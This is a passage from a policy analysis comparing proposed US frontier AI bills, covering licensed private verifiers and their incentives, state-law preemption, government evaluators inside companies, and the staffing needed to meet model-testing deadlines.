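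But the developers are the customers, so verifiers might compete by being easy to satisfy. The market would also be tiny, with only about five frontier laboratories by the Institute for Security and Technology's count.

The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from leniency only if someone discovers its mistakes, and catastrophes are rare. If an unsafe model had a 2% chance each year of failing visibly, a verifier could approve it for ten years and still have about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of never being caught. The Under Secretary would therefore need to regularly use the power to order extra assessments, and have other experts repeat some of each verifier's tests.

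Revoking a licence could also be difficult if only two or three verifiers existed, because their clients might have nobody else to hire. FedRAMP faced similar pressure when it authorised a Microsoft product despite its reviewers' doubts, because agencies already depended on the product. The bill would require the GAO to report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent enough. Having the Under Secretary assign a verifier to each developer would be a simpler safeguard.

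Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting developers set security rules and by exempting verifiers' reports from public-records requests.

Virginia chose in SB 384 to study licensed verifiers first. The study's results would also matter for the FRONTIER Act, because the Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding its methods adequate. If the study found no objective measures of AI risk, the Under Secretary would rely largely on expert judgement and might license two verifiers with very different standards.

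### What the November revision changed

The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The ban covered fewer subjects than the one in the Great American AI Act, but it had no end date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put the earlier draft's ban at three years.

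The bans drew opposition from several directions. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful overall because of its ban on state laws. The Washington Examiner quoted conservative Republican Representative Chip Roy calling such a ban a "non-starter". In September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged senators to set a federal minimum and let states go further. It also asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards written by the government, not the companies.

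The revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit, or accept the federal one instead if it found the two equivalent. The revision still relies on private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three newest proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Trahan may also have lost her main Republican partner, Obernolte, over the change. She says she is still talking to him, but he has not formally joined the new version.

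### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. MONITOR would also require approval before release but would leave the testing to private verifiers.

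SAFE AI would go further than the other proposals. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

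Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for their next contract, and could use classified knowledge about weapons that a private firm might not have. Testing before internal use could also catch problems that a check just before release would miss, like those behind the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's view of the risks and hope to work there later. They would also answer to political leaders, who might want a favoured company's model released quickly. Moving evaluators between companies and recording their findings before officials decide would reduce both problems.

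The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry for about five laboratories. But it might not be faster. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers might take just as long. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and then licensed the first verifier at once, developers would have another year to hire one.

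### Why a testing deadline depends on staff

Giving the government 30 days by law to test a model doesn't ensure that it can finish the tests in that time. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

If five developers each released a major model every 110 days, they would release about 17 models a year in total. The Federation of American Scientists' rough figure is one staff-year per model, so 17 testers could do the work if it were spread evenly over the year. But if three developers released models in the same month, the agency would need 36 testers to finish within 30 days, as many as the EU's whole evaluation unit had in August. Testing for biological risks, or testing models that a company used only internally, would require more testers.

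If the law lets a developer release its model once the agency's deadline passes, a short-staffed agency will let through models that nobody has tested properly. If the developer must wait for approval, the same shortage will delay safe models too, and officials will be under pressure to approve models after a quick look. Congress could reduce both risks by charging developers for the testers their models require. Companies that spend billions of dollars on AI could easily afford a few dozen salaries. The FRONTIER Act's registration fees would not pay for these testers, because they cover only the cost of running the register.
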